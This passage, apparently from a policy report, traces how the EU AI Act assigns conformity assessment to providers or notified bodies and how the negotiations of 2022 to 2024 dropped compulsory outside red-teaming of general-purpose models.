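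The White Paper also cited research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who had found that some facial analysis programs often misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women but rarely that of lighter-skinned men.

The Commission let providers assess their own software for asylum and border procedures, even though elsewhere in the proposal it described people in those procedures as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities' decisions. Severity alone therefore does not explain where it drew the line, and neither the memorandum nor recital 64 explains why it treated biometrics differently. Biometrics may be easier to examine. An assessor can run face recognition software on thousands of labelled photographs and count the wrong matches for each group, but has no comparable set of correct answers for asylum claims.

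The exception in the adopted Act covers remote identification systems as well as software that uses biometric data to infer people's emotions or sort them into categories. But it is less strict than the memorandum implied. The Commission had written that remote identification systems would be subject to third-party assessment, but under Article 43 a provider that fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications can choose internal control.

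### Internal control under Annex VI

*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025), a guide for companies, sets out the three checks in Annex VI. The provider first checks that its quality management system meets the requirements of Article 17. That article requires written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management and incident reporting, among other matters, and a description of the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

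Next, the provider uses the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets each of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. For a CV-ranking tool, the provider would compare the recorded error rates and data sources with the rules on accuracy and data quality. The provider should notice at this step if the documentation shows that nobody tested how the tool treats older applicants.

Finally, the provider verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. This can catch a different kind of fault, such as a team describing a test for age bias and then skipping it to meet a release date.

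If all three checks succeed, the provider signs the declaration of conformity and keeps it available to authorities for ten years. According to Serban and colleagues, the declaration must identify the system and any standards used, and state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. If the system processes personal data, the provider must also declare that it complies with data protection law. The provider then adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software that customers access online.

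A provider that uses internal control must meet the same substantive requirements as one assessed by a notified body, and it risks penalties if it signs a false declaration. But none of the three checks requires the staff who examine the system to be independent of those who built it, so the developer who chose the training data could also judge whether the data is adequate.

### Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII

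#### The application and the quality audit

The European Commission's *Annex VII* combines an audit of the company with an examination of each system. The provider applies for a notified body to assess its quality management system. The application lists every AI system the quality management system covers and includes the technical documentation for each, along with a written declaration that the provider has not made the same application to another body. The provider submits a separate application, with a similar declaration, for assessment of the technical documentation of the system it wants to sell.

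The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17 and gives its reasons. The provider must then follow the approved procedures. If the provider wants to change them or add another AI system to the list, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether a new assessment is needed.

These tasks require knowledge of both organisations and products. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the European association of accreditation bodies therefore recommends that assessors under Annex VII meet the standard for product certifiers. A firm that audits only management systems would lack the right competence.

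#### Access to data and models

Under the European Commission's text, the notified body starts its examination of a system with the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it must receive full access to the data sets the provider used for training, validation and testing. The provider can grant this access remotely. The notified body may ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

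Access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, the numerical values learned in training, is harder to obtain. It must be necessary to judge conformity, and the assessor must first have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. The assessor must also make a reasoned request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

This order protects providers from handing over the model's parameters, their most valuable asset, for a routine check. Often the assessor will have little need for them, because it can measure error rates by running the software. The restriction could matter more if the assessor needs to find out why the system makes certain errors, or whether the model it tested is the one the provider sells. An assessor that depends on the provider for future business may also hesitate to argue that every other method has failed.

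Annex VII lets assessors do more than review paperwork, but it does not require them to repeat tests they find convincing, so they could still make the PIP auditors' mistake of trusting records that look adequate.

#### The certificate and later checks

If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate for a limited period and may attach conditions. If the notified body refuses, it must explain why in detail. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

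After approval, the notified body periodically audits the provider to make sure it follows its quality procedures. It can visit the sites where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, and it may retest certified systems. Unlike the medical device rules that followed the PIP scandal, the European Commission's published text of Annex VII does not specify how often audits must happen or require unannounced visits.

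The provider must also report any change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider makes this decision alone. According to Serban and colleagues, a distributor or customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system generally becomes its provider and must arrange the new assessment.

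### A face recognition company with and without standards

Suppose a company sells software that compares faces at stadium entrances with photographs of banned supporters. The software identifies people at a distance, so it falls under the biometric part of Annex III. If harmonised standards cover all of the Act's requirements for the product and the company has applied them in full, Article 43, as the European Commission publishes it, lets the company choose between internal control and a notified body.

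If the company chooses internal control, its own staff check the quality procedures and the technical documentation. They might use the method in the standard to compare wrong matches across age groups and skin tones, and confirm that the developers tested the version now on sale. The company then signs the declaration without any outsider having seen the test images or repeated the comparisons. It could still hire a notified body, perhaps because football clubs want an independent opinion.

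If the company sells the same software but has applied only part of the accuracy standard, because its engineers prefer their own test, it must use a notified body. It must also use one if neither standards nor common specifications exist, as is currently the case for most of the Act's requirements, or if common specifications exist and the company has not applied them. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the company needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

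The notified body audits the company and reads the documentation. It might notice that the test set contains very few photographs of older women with dark skin. It could then ask the company for further tests, and run its own if it found those unconvincing. If it found that the training data did not meet the requirements, the company would have to retrain the model and apply again.

After certification, the company may want to add a feature that it says can detect aggressive moods. This would change the system's intended purpose, so the company must tell the notified body first.

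In both cases the software scans the same crowd and poses the same risk. The law treats the companies differently because a standard provides a common test, whereas someone has to judge whether a company's own method is good enough. This argument is reasonable if the standard is precise, but a vague one would leave the company almost as much discretion as no standard. Also, under internal control, nobody outside the company confirms before sale that it followed the standard correctly.

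Neither procedure determines whether a stadium may use the software. The European Commission stated in the proposal that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other legislation, such as data protection law.

#### Police and migration authorities

The procedure changes again if the company sells its software to the police or to an immigration or asylum authority. Under the European Commission's text of Article 43, the market surveillance authority responsible for those users then acts as the notified body, so the company cannot choose its assessor as it could when selling to a private stadium. The rule also covers systems for EU institutions.

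The rule applies only within the Annex VII procedure. A company that has fully applied harmonised standards can still choose internal control, even for software it sells to the police. Other law enforcement tools in Annex III, such as software that evaluates the reliability of evidence, always go through internal control.

A public authority does not compete for customers, so it has less reason to be lenient than a commercial assessor. But it faces a different conflict, because it may have to investigate a system it approved if the software later causes harm. It also needs enough technical staff to do a notified body's work in addition to its ordinary supervision.

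### How product law decides which AI is high-risk

For AI in regulated products, the Act relies on product laws both to identify high-risk systems and to supply the assessment procedure. To examine the consequences, Jacobs and colleagues built a large table of product categories and the assessment procedures in the AI Act, the 2008 template and the individual product laws. They marked which procedures a manufacturer could use for each product, including alternatives and combinations. They analysed the Act as it stood before the July 2026 amendments.

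Their table shows that every module in the 2008 template is available for at least some of these products. It also shows that whether an AI safety component counts as high-risk depends on decisions lawmakers made before they considered AI, because the component qualifies only if the product law requires an outside assessment. Otherwise, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply, even if adding AI has made the product more dangerous. The following examples come from their analysis.

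| Product with an AI safety component | Does product law require an outside assessor? | Is the AI high-risk under this route? |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment in the lowest risk category | No | No |
| Protective equipment in the middle risk category | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary medical device in the highest risk class | Yes | Yes |
| Custom-made implant in the highest risk class | Yes | Yes |
| Other custom-made medical device in the highest risk class | No | No |

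Linking AI risk to product risk often makes sense, since an error in a machine's control software is probably less serious if the machine cannot injure anyone. But an existing product category may reflect the dangers of the product without AI. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring outside assessment when a safety function uses machine learning with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. Jacobs and colleagues found no comparable rule in most of the other product laws.

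Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. Read literally, the Act would then not treat the product's AI as high-risk, because outside assessment was not compulsory. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because Article 43 requires manufacturers using this option to also apply standards covering the AI requirements, which would be pointless if the AI were not high-risk. The version of Article 43 that the Parliament and the Council adopted in 2026 fits this interpretation, since it lets manufacturers of high-risk products keep the option (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

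#### The gap for custom-made medical devices

Jacobs and colleagues consider the exemption in the last row of the table a particularly severe flaw. The Medical Devices Regulation does not require a notified body for custom-made devices, except for implants in the highest risk class. They give the example of custom-made software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment, which is exempt even when a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

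Such software would not count as high-risk, so its provider would avoid both the outside assessment and the Act's requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Medical device law would still apply. Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers probably did not intend this result and should correct it urgently. They do not estimate how many AI devices fall into this legal gap. The number may be small today, though they expect AI to be particularly relevant to personalised medicine.

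#### No continuing outside check under Annex VI

Jacobs and colleagues also criticise the main procedure for stand-alone systems. Annex VI requires a one-time assessment of the quality management system and the plan for monitoring after sale, with no equivalent of the periodic audits in Annex VII. They argue that a single inspection cannot settle whether a system is safe if it keeps learning or its behaviour is hard to explain. An assessor also needs to know how the company responds when the system changes or does something unexpected.

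The provider of the CV-ranking tool must monitor it after sale under either procedure. If a notified body were involved, an auditor would eventually ask to see the monitoring results and could check what the company did about complaints from older applicants. Under internal control, nobody outside the company looks at the results unless a market surveillance authority decides to investigate.

The authors work for the body that accredits German assessors, which would have more to do if notified bodies were used more widely, although they write in their own names. Readers can check their argument about the missing audits without trusting their neutrality, because the difference is visible in the two annexes. Their legal analysis does not measure how much harm regular audits would prevent.

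### The early critics, and the replies on cost and capacity

Criticism began soon after the Commission published the proposal. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) supported different rules for different levels of risk but had significant concerns, including about the enforcement regime. They pointed out that the Commission had taken much of the wording from the 2008 product safety template and had combined removing trade barriers with protecting fundamental rights.

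They also pointed out that the proposed ban on manipulative AI depended on the provider's intention, and that few sellers would admit to intending manipulation. A seller could also offer a general tool and leave the customer to configure it for the forbidden use. Internal control has a similar weakness, because the provider defines the intended purpose against which it then assesses its own system.

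The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises EU lawmakers on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, called in September 2021 for outside assessment of all high-risk AI. Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing companies, objected to how the draft classified products. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it warned in 2021 that the rules overlooked the additional risks AI could bring to products not subject to compulsory outside assessment. Its members would profit from more mandatory testing, but the later mapping supports this objection.

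Others concentrated on making self-assessment more reliable. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, wanted stronger institutional safeguards for internal checks, and verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts. Notified bodies need verifiable criteria as well.

#### What outside assessment would cost

The European Commission wanted to keep compliance costs to a minimum. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, it estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of the system's value. A business using the system might spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

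Judging by these rough estimates, cost seems a modest objection for an average system. The Commission made them before anyone had written the standards, and its range for verification does not separate internal from outside checks. Fixed fees would burden small companies more, and a provider that often changes its product might have to pay for several assessments. The estimates also leave out the sales a company loses while it waits for an assessor.

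The stronger reply to the critics was that notified bodies would lack capacity. When the Commission published the proposal in April 2021, the medical device industry was about to enter a new regime with far too few notified bodies. Annex III covers hiring, education, credit, policing and several other fields, each of which needs different expertise. If every provider had needed a certificate from the first day, many useful systems would probably have waited for review, or assessors would have approved them after a superficial one.

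This argument supports a delay more clearly than a permanent exemption. Recital 64 referred to an initial phase, but lawmakers set no end date for it. Instead, they let the Commission extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. Under the Commission's version of Article 43, it may impose all of Annex VII or only parts of it. For example, it could require an outside audit of a recruitment company's quality procedures without requiring a certificate for each tool.

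The two conditions on this power, the record of internal control and the capacity of notified bodies, are sensible, but both could keep the present arrangement in place. Internal control produces few independent findings that would reveal its failures, so the Commission will depend on incident reports and inspections by national authorities. Notified bodies have little reason to hire specialists in recruitment or credit scoring while the law gives them no such systems to assess. Announcing an extension several years before it takes effect would give them a reason to hire these specialists.

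## How general-purpose models got a separate regime, 2022 to 2024

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider designs and sells them for. That purpose determines whether a system is high-risk and gives an assessor something to measure. For a CV-ranking tool, the assessor can check how often it rejects qualified applicants, or whether its training data resembles the people who will apply.

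A large language model has no single purpose. The same model can rank CVs, write code and answer medical questions, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for drafting emails may be unacceptable in one that advises patients. Under the 2021 approach, a developer that sold only the model had no high-risk system to assess, even if hundreds of other companies built high-risk systems on it.

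Kutterer, in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, points to a recital in the proposal under which suppliers of "pre-trained models and data" should cooperate, as appropriate, with the companies that build systems. The Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as those trained to classify images, and expected whoever built a high-risk system to get the necessary information from its suppliers. This is less realistic for a small recruitment software company that rents a model from one of the world's largest technology firms, because the small company has little power to demand details of the training data and cannot fix faults in the model.

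Some risks also arise before anyone builds an application. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that during training a model acquires abilities such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and that every system built on it inherits them. Checking one application at a time may never reveal these abilities, because a recruiter testing the CV-ranking tool, for example, has no reason to ask it for malware.

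### The Council's general approach and Parliament's Article 28b

Member states take six-month turns chairing the Council, and each presidency revises the drafts it inherits. Slovenia's draft in late 2021 explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France added a separate title for it in 2022. The Czech presidency then finished the Council's negotiating position, which ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

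Article 4b of the Council's *General approach* (2022) would have applied "certain requirements for high-risk AI systems" to general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses. Before they applied, the Commission would have had to hold a consultation, study the likely effects, and adapt the requirements through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation on which member states' representatives vote. The Council wanted national governments to "keep the final say". Kutterer suggests that postponing the details also avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging.

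The Council's text required no outside check. Under Article 4b, providers of general-purpose systems would use internal control, and Article 4c exempted any provider that in good faith excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. In *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, urged lawmakers to delete the exemption, warning that developers could "relinquish responsibility using a standard legal disclaimer". For example, a model developer could have ruled out recruitment in its terms of use, and makers of CV-ranking tools would have had to find another model or ignore the terms.

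The Parliament was slower and had time to react to ChatGPT. Its position of 14 June 2023 regulated "foundation models", a term that Stanford researchers coined in 2021. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition, which covered models "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many tasks. The new Article 28b applied to foundation models of any size. Providers would have to look for ways a model could foreseeably harm people's health, safety or rights, damage the environment, or undermine democracy and the rule of law. They would then have to reduce these risks and document any that remained. They would also have to design their models for adequate performance, predictability, interpretability and cybersecurity.

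Article 28b mentioned independent experts, but law firms disagreed about whether providers had to use them. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* said that providers would need to test their models with such experts. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) described them as people on whom providers "may seek to rely". The wording supports Sidley's reading, because providers were to use "appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts", which makes experts only an example. A provider could probably have complied using only its own tests and analysis. The article also let the provider decide who counted as independent.

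So neither the Council nor the Parliament entered the final negotiations with a firm demand for outside assessment of models. That demand arose during the negotiations.

### The Spanish presidency's plan for outside testers

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle their differences in trilogues, which are closed meetings between their negotiators. In early October 2023 the Commission suggested dividing foundation models into two tiers. All foundation models would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, and those in the upper tier might also need third-party audits. The Commission made the suggestion orally, and the public account of it, in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), comes from a newsletter that quoted a press report.

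Spain, which then held the Council presidency, set out a much more detailed plan in a note to member states dated 17 October 2023. It proposed outside testing for "very capable" foundation models, whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and which researchers might not yet fully understand. It proposed the same for general-purpose systems used on a large scale, provisionally those with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users.

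Before releasing a very capable model, and again after retraining it, the provider would have to arrange "regular external red-teaming through vetted red-testers". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws, for example by trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon. The planned AI Office would vet the testers and keep a register for providers to choose from, and providers would send the Office the results. The presidency modelled the register on the "trusted flaggers" of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from these approved organisations.

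After a model's release, the Office would organise "regular compliance controls" by independent auditors or researchers. For very capable models, these controls would cover the transparency duties. An auditor might find that a provider had left a failed test out of its documentation, but the plan did not ask the auditor to decide whether the model was safe enough to stay on sale.

The plan resembled notified-body assessment in that an approved outsider would examine the product before sale, but the tester would issue no certificate and apply no pass mark. If a red team got a model to explain how to make a toxin, the Office would receive the report and the provider would have to handle the problem through its own risk management. The Office could suspend a model as a last resort. The presidency did not say who would pay the testers, though it suggested a levy on providers of these models and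 systems to fund the Office's additional staff.

Some organisations wanted outsiders to test the models. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended giving vetted researchers access to models so they could test for vulnerabilities and risks to rights. ORCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, wanted the Act to require "extensive testing led by independent auditors". Its proposal went further than the Spanish one because the auditors would examine both whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it tended to do so.

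Industry objected to several parts of the plan. Hub France IA, a French AI association, found the idea of vetted red-testers "not sufficiently clear" and rejected the definition of very capable models as impractical. In an October lobbying paper, Google (2023) cautioned against a multi-tier framework and questioned using size thresholds to approximate risk. Hub France IA's complaint about clarity had some basis, since the October note did not explain how long testing should last, how much access testers would get, or what a provider should do if two teams disagreed.

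On 7 November, three weeks after proposing compulsory external testing, the presidency circulated a draft on supervision that weakened the requirement. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), upper-tier models, now called "high-impact", would still undergo adversarial evaluation, but by "internal or qualified external red teams", so a provider's own employees could do the work. The Commission would still have the power to audit models and, according to Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models*, could delegate those audits to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers.

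### The dispute of November 2023

The negotiations nearly collapsed a few days later. France and Germany wanted the planned rules for foundation models withdrawn, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting early in response. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*) that when he left the room he would have put the chance of agreement at "maybe 0% or 10%". Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) dates the deadlock to 10 November and lists Italy among the governments that refused to accept the rules.

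The three countries then set out an alternative in a joint paper, which the press reported around 19 November. TechInformed quotes them as proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposing "un-tested norms". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a standard description of a model. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reports that the published information would include the results of bias studies and the model's intended uses. A European body would draw up guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that there would be no sanctions at first.

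These accounts of the paper mention no outside testing before or after release. The three governments reasoned that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", not in the technology. This reasoning fits a CV-ranking tool, whose risks depend on who uses it and how, but it fits poorly with a model that can help someone write malware through any interface. Even if the risks do lie in the application, the company building it still needs reliable information about the model.

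On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise to break the deadlock, which kept two tiers but used codes of practice for models with systemic risks. The Spanish presidency took the same approach in its compromise text of 28 November, which it described to member states as containing "only very limited obligations". All providers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate their models using standardised methods and document the results. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to help draw up the codes, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack.

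The compulsory external red-teaming and the regular audits had disappeared. An annex on documentation required providers to describe, where applicable, their measures for "(internal and/or external) adversarial testing". A provider that followed an approved code would also gain a presumption of conformity, as makers of boilers and lifts do when they follow harmonised standards.

The November text kept one role for outsiders. The Commission could evaluate a model, and appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents were insufficient or if it wanted to investigate a systemic risk. These experts would have had no routine part in checking models before release.

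### The December deal

The research centre Stanford CRFM (2023) reported on 1 December, a few days before the last trilogue, that the Parliament wanted binding requirements, the Commission supported two tiers and the Council was still divided. The trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that negotiators had agreed provisional terms on general-purpose AI by early on the 7th, and that rules on police use of AI then held up the talks.

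The Parliament got legal duties for models, backed by fines, while the Council got codes of practice as the main way to comply and a year's delay before the Commission could impose any fines. The computing threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, was also a compromise. It was higher than the Parliament had initially wanted and lower than the 10^26 in the Council's mandate, according to the Council's *Analysis of the final compromise text* (2024). Kutterer reports that proposals during the talks had ranged from 10^21 to 10^26.

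The deal also narrowed the November text's duty to evaluate from all general-purpose models to only those with systemic risk. For those models, however, it made adversarial testing an explicit legal duty instead of an item in an annex. Codes of practice no longer gave a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards would give. This left the Commission freer to question a provider that had signed a code. The deal did not restore the compulsory outside testing in the October plan.

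Officials turned the political agreement into a full legal text in January 2024. The Parliament approved it in March and the Council in May.

### How a model comes under the stricter rules

Article 51 places a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Kutterer calls the definitions tautological. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, but neither definition identifies which capabilities are dangerous. Kutterer also asks what happens to risks such as disinformation that first appeared in smaller models and later grow to a systemic scale.

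The threshold of 10^25 operations gives providers a simpler test. They can roughly estimate training computation by multiplying the speed of the computers by the number of seconds they ran. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second on average. After 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the chips have performed just over 10^25 operations, and the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Under the Council's figure of 10^26, the same chips would have to run for more than nine months.

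The presidency had explained in October that it wanted such a threshold because nobody yet had tools to predict or measure these capabilities, so researchers used computation as a proxy. Computation is a convenient proxy because a company knows how much computing time it has bought, and Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sees the threshold as a use of that knowledge. But as Kutterer points out, developers keep learning to build more capable models with less computation. A smaller model trained on more and better data can outperform a larger one that used more computation. The Commission must therefore adjust the threshold as technology develops. When it designates a model below the threshold, it may consider the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users, including whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access.

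A provider may have to notify the Commission before its model is finished. According to *Recital 112* of the EU AI Act, providers plan and reserve computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. Early notice gives the AI Office time to talk to the provider before release. The recital describes this as especially important for open-source models, because making a model comply may be harder once anyone can download it.

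Kutterer compares the provider's right to contest the classification to the procedure for large online platforms under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Kutterer thinks lawmakers may have included the right because they knew so little about these risks.

### The four duties in Article 55 and the choice of tester

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model and mostly requires documents. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative must verify that the provider has prepared the technical documentation and met its other obligations. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Few people outside the company have a comparable legal duty to check anything about a model. But the provider chooses the representative, and the Act does not require the representative to test the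 model.

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from developing, selling or using the model.
- They must record serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
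- They must adequately protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against cyberattacks.

None of these duties mentions an outside assessor. The only guidance on who should do the testing is in recital 114 and Annex XI. The recital describes adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", and says models should be evaluated particularly before their first release. Annex XI, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, kept the November wording almost unchanged. Where applicable, the provider must describe its measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing".

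Suppose a company's own security team spends six weeks trying to make a new model help with a cyberattack. The team records its attempts, the developers correct the worst faults, and the company releases the model. The company's choice of tester complies with the Act. It did not have to hire an outside laboratory, though if it had, it would have had to describe that work in the documentation. Courts and officials can use a recital to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. The Commission might still argue that in-house testing was inadequate for a particular model, because Article 55 requires methods that reflect the state of the art. That argument would be stronger if leading developers routinely used outside testers.

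Under recital 97, a developer that uses its own model only for inessential internal processes, without affecting anyone's rights, is normally exempt from the rules for models. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Even a legal requirement for providers to evaluate their own models is unusual internationally. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions and found that only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Their sample leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, so it cannot show whether the EU's rules are stricter than those two countries' rules.

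### The three procedures compared

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) | Models with systemic risk (Articles 51 to 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider | A notified body, or a public authority if the customer is a police, migration or asylum authority | The provider, with outside testers if it wants them |
| When | Before sale | Before sale, then in periodic audits | Mainly before release, then throughout the model's life |
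| Against what | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems and quality management | The same requirements | The duties in Articles 53 and 55, usually by following a code of practice |
| What is issued | The provider's declaration of conformity and the CE marking | A certificate from the notified body, followed by the provider's declaration and the CE marking | No certificate, declaration or marking |
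| What happens when the product changes | The provider decides whether the change is substantial and requires a new assessment | The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate | The provider updates its risk assessment and documentation |
| Who supervises | National market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | The same authorities, while a notifying authority supervises the notified body | The Commission, through the AI Office |

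A declaration of conformity would be hard to write for a general-purpose model. To declare that a model meets a requirement, the provider needs to know what task it must perform and how well, and Article 55 specifies neither. It requires providers to keep looking for risks and reducing them. A provider could truthfully declare that it had tested the model thoroughly, but not that the model was safe for every use customers might find. This difficulty explains the lack of a CE marking better than the lack of an outside tester, since an outsider can look for dangerous behaviour without certifying that none exists.

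A business that fine-tunes another company's model, training it further for a particular field, may become the provider of a new model. Teichmann notes that recital 109 limits such a provider's documentation to the changes it made, so the business can rely on the original developer's documents for the rest.

### Why lawmakers chose this arrangement

#### Reasons in the official documents

The best-documented reason is that nobody had reliable ways to measure what these models could do. The Spanish presidency wrote in October 2023 that knowledge of systemic risks and the tools for dealing with them were "still evolving", so providers should discuss best practice and draw up a voluntary code. But in the same note it proposed compulsory red-teaming by outsiders, so it evidently thought they could do useful work without agreed standards. The lack of standards therefore explains why lawmakers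 chose codes and could not write a certification procedure, but not why they dropped outside testing.

Official papers also refer to the speed of change. The Council's analysis of the deal emphasises that the Commission must keep the computing threshold up to date, and the November text called for regular reviews of the codes. Kutterer supports codes because European standards bodies, which work by consensus, may not keep pace with AI. A code can also set commitments suited to a particular kind of model. But Kutterer warns that participants report on their own performance, and doubts that it makes sense to ask companies to write a code that a harmonised standard may soon replace.

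The presidency also argued explicitly for one central supervisor. It said the models' complexity made it important to concentrate expertise, and it wanted the AI Office inside the Commission to save the cost of a new agency. It expected the Office to become an "international reference point", as the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on such models. Central supervision could have been combined with outside testing, as in the October plan, under which the Office would have approved the testers.

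None of this explains why external testing in October became "internal or qualified external" testing in November. In the 28 November note, the presidency wrote only that its compromise took account of "most recent feedback from the delegations", meaning the member states. That shows governments influenced the text, but not which of them objected to outside testers or why.

#### Reasons that commentators infer

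The presidency did not mention a shortage of competent assessors in its October 2023 proposals on foundation models. It planned to create a register of testers and help them develop their methods. A shortage would be a plausible reason for the separate model regime, because few people outside the leading laboratories had experience of testing the most advanced models in 2023. But the Commission had cited a shortage to justify self-assessment of high-risk systems, and attributing the model regime to one extends that argument to different products.

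The small number of providers is another possible reason. A national authority may have thousands of high-risk systems to watch, while the stricter rules for models, in Kutterer's words, target "a small number of players". The AI Office can realistically know each company and ask for its documents, so it may need an intermediary less than a national authority would. But a small number of providers also makes outside testing easier to organise, because a few dozen models a year would not overwhelm assessors as medical devices did after 2021.

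The EU had a recent precedent for supervising a few large companies in this way, the Digital Services Act. Kutterer observes that the AI Act's rules for models have the same structure, with basic duties for everyone and heavier ones for the largest. But the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the AI Act has no such requirement for models.

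Industrial policy is a well-documented motive of the governments that opposed strict rules. France and Germany argued openly that such rules would hurt European companies such as Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) predicted that the stricter tier would mainly affect providers from outside Europe, but Mistral hoped to compete with those providers, and a threshold that spared it in 2023 could apply to it later. The Council's higher threshold of 10^26 would have delayed this. But whatever the threshold or Mistral's size, lawmakers did not have to let the companies above the threshold choose their own testers.

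There is also good evidence that companies lobbied. Google attacked the tiered approach in its paper, as did Hub France IA in its statement, and Stanford CRFM noted that Mistral had complained loudly about the compliance burden. Critics concluded that the companies had persuaded governments to weaken the law. This is probably true of the obligations as a whole, because the three-country paper closely matched what industry wanted and the list of duties became much shorter afterwards.

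The evidence is weaker for outside testing in particular. The presidency made outside testing optional on 7 November, before the breakdown on the 10th and before the press reported the joint paper, so the paper cannot have started the retreat. The same governments may, however, have objected privately in October, when the presidency asked for early feedback. Their replies would show who opposed compulsory outside testing, and whether they doubted the testers' competence or wanted to spare companies the cost.

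## The Code of Practice and its limited role for outside evaluators, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The dispute over outside testers therefore resumed when experts began drafting the code in autumn 2024. The final version, published in July 2025, went further than the Act. Companies that sign it must normally have outside evaluators test a new model before release. But each company chooses its own evaluators, and they do not have to review its reasons for releasing the model.

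### Who wrote the Code

Thirteen independent experts, whom the AI Office appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote the code. Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, wrote the chapter on safety and security. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Office chose the experts for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and sought a balance of gender and geography.

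Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part in the drafting. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies whose models the Code would cover. In June 2025 the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory took concerns about conflicts of interest in the drafting to the European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the groups accused the Commission of failing to respond to them.

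The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission published the final version on 10 July, about three weeks before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

### How the rule on outside testing changed

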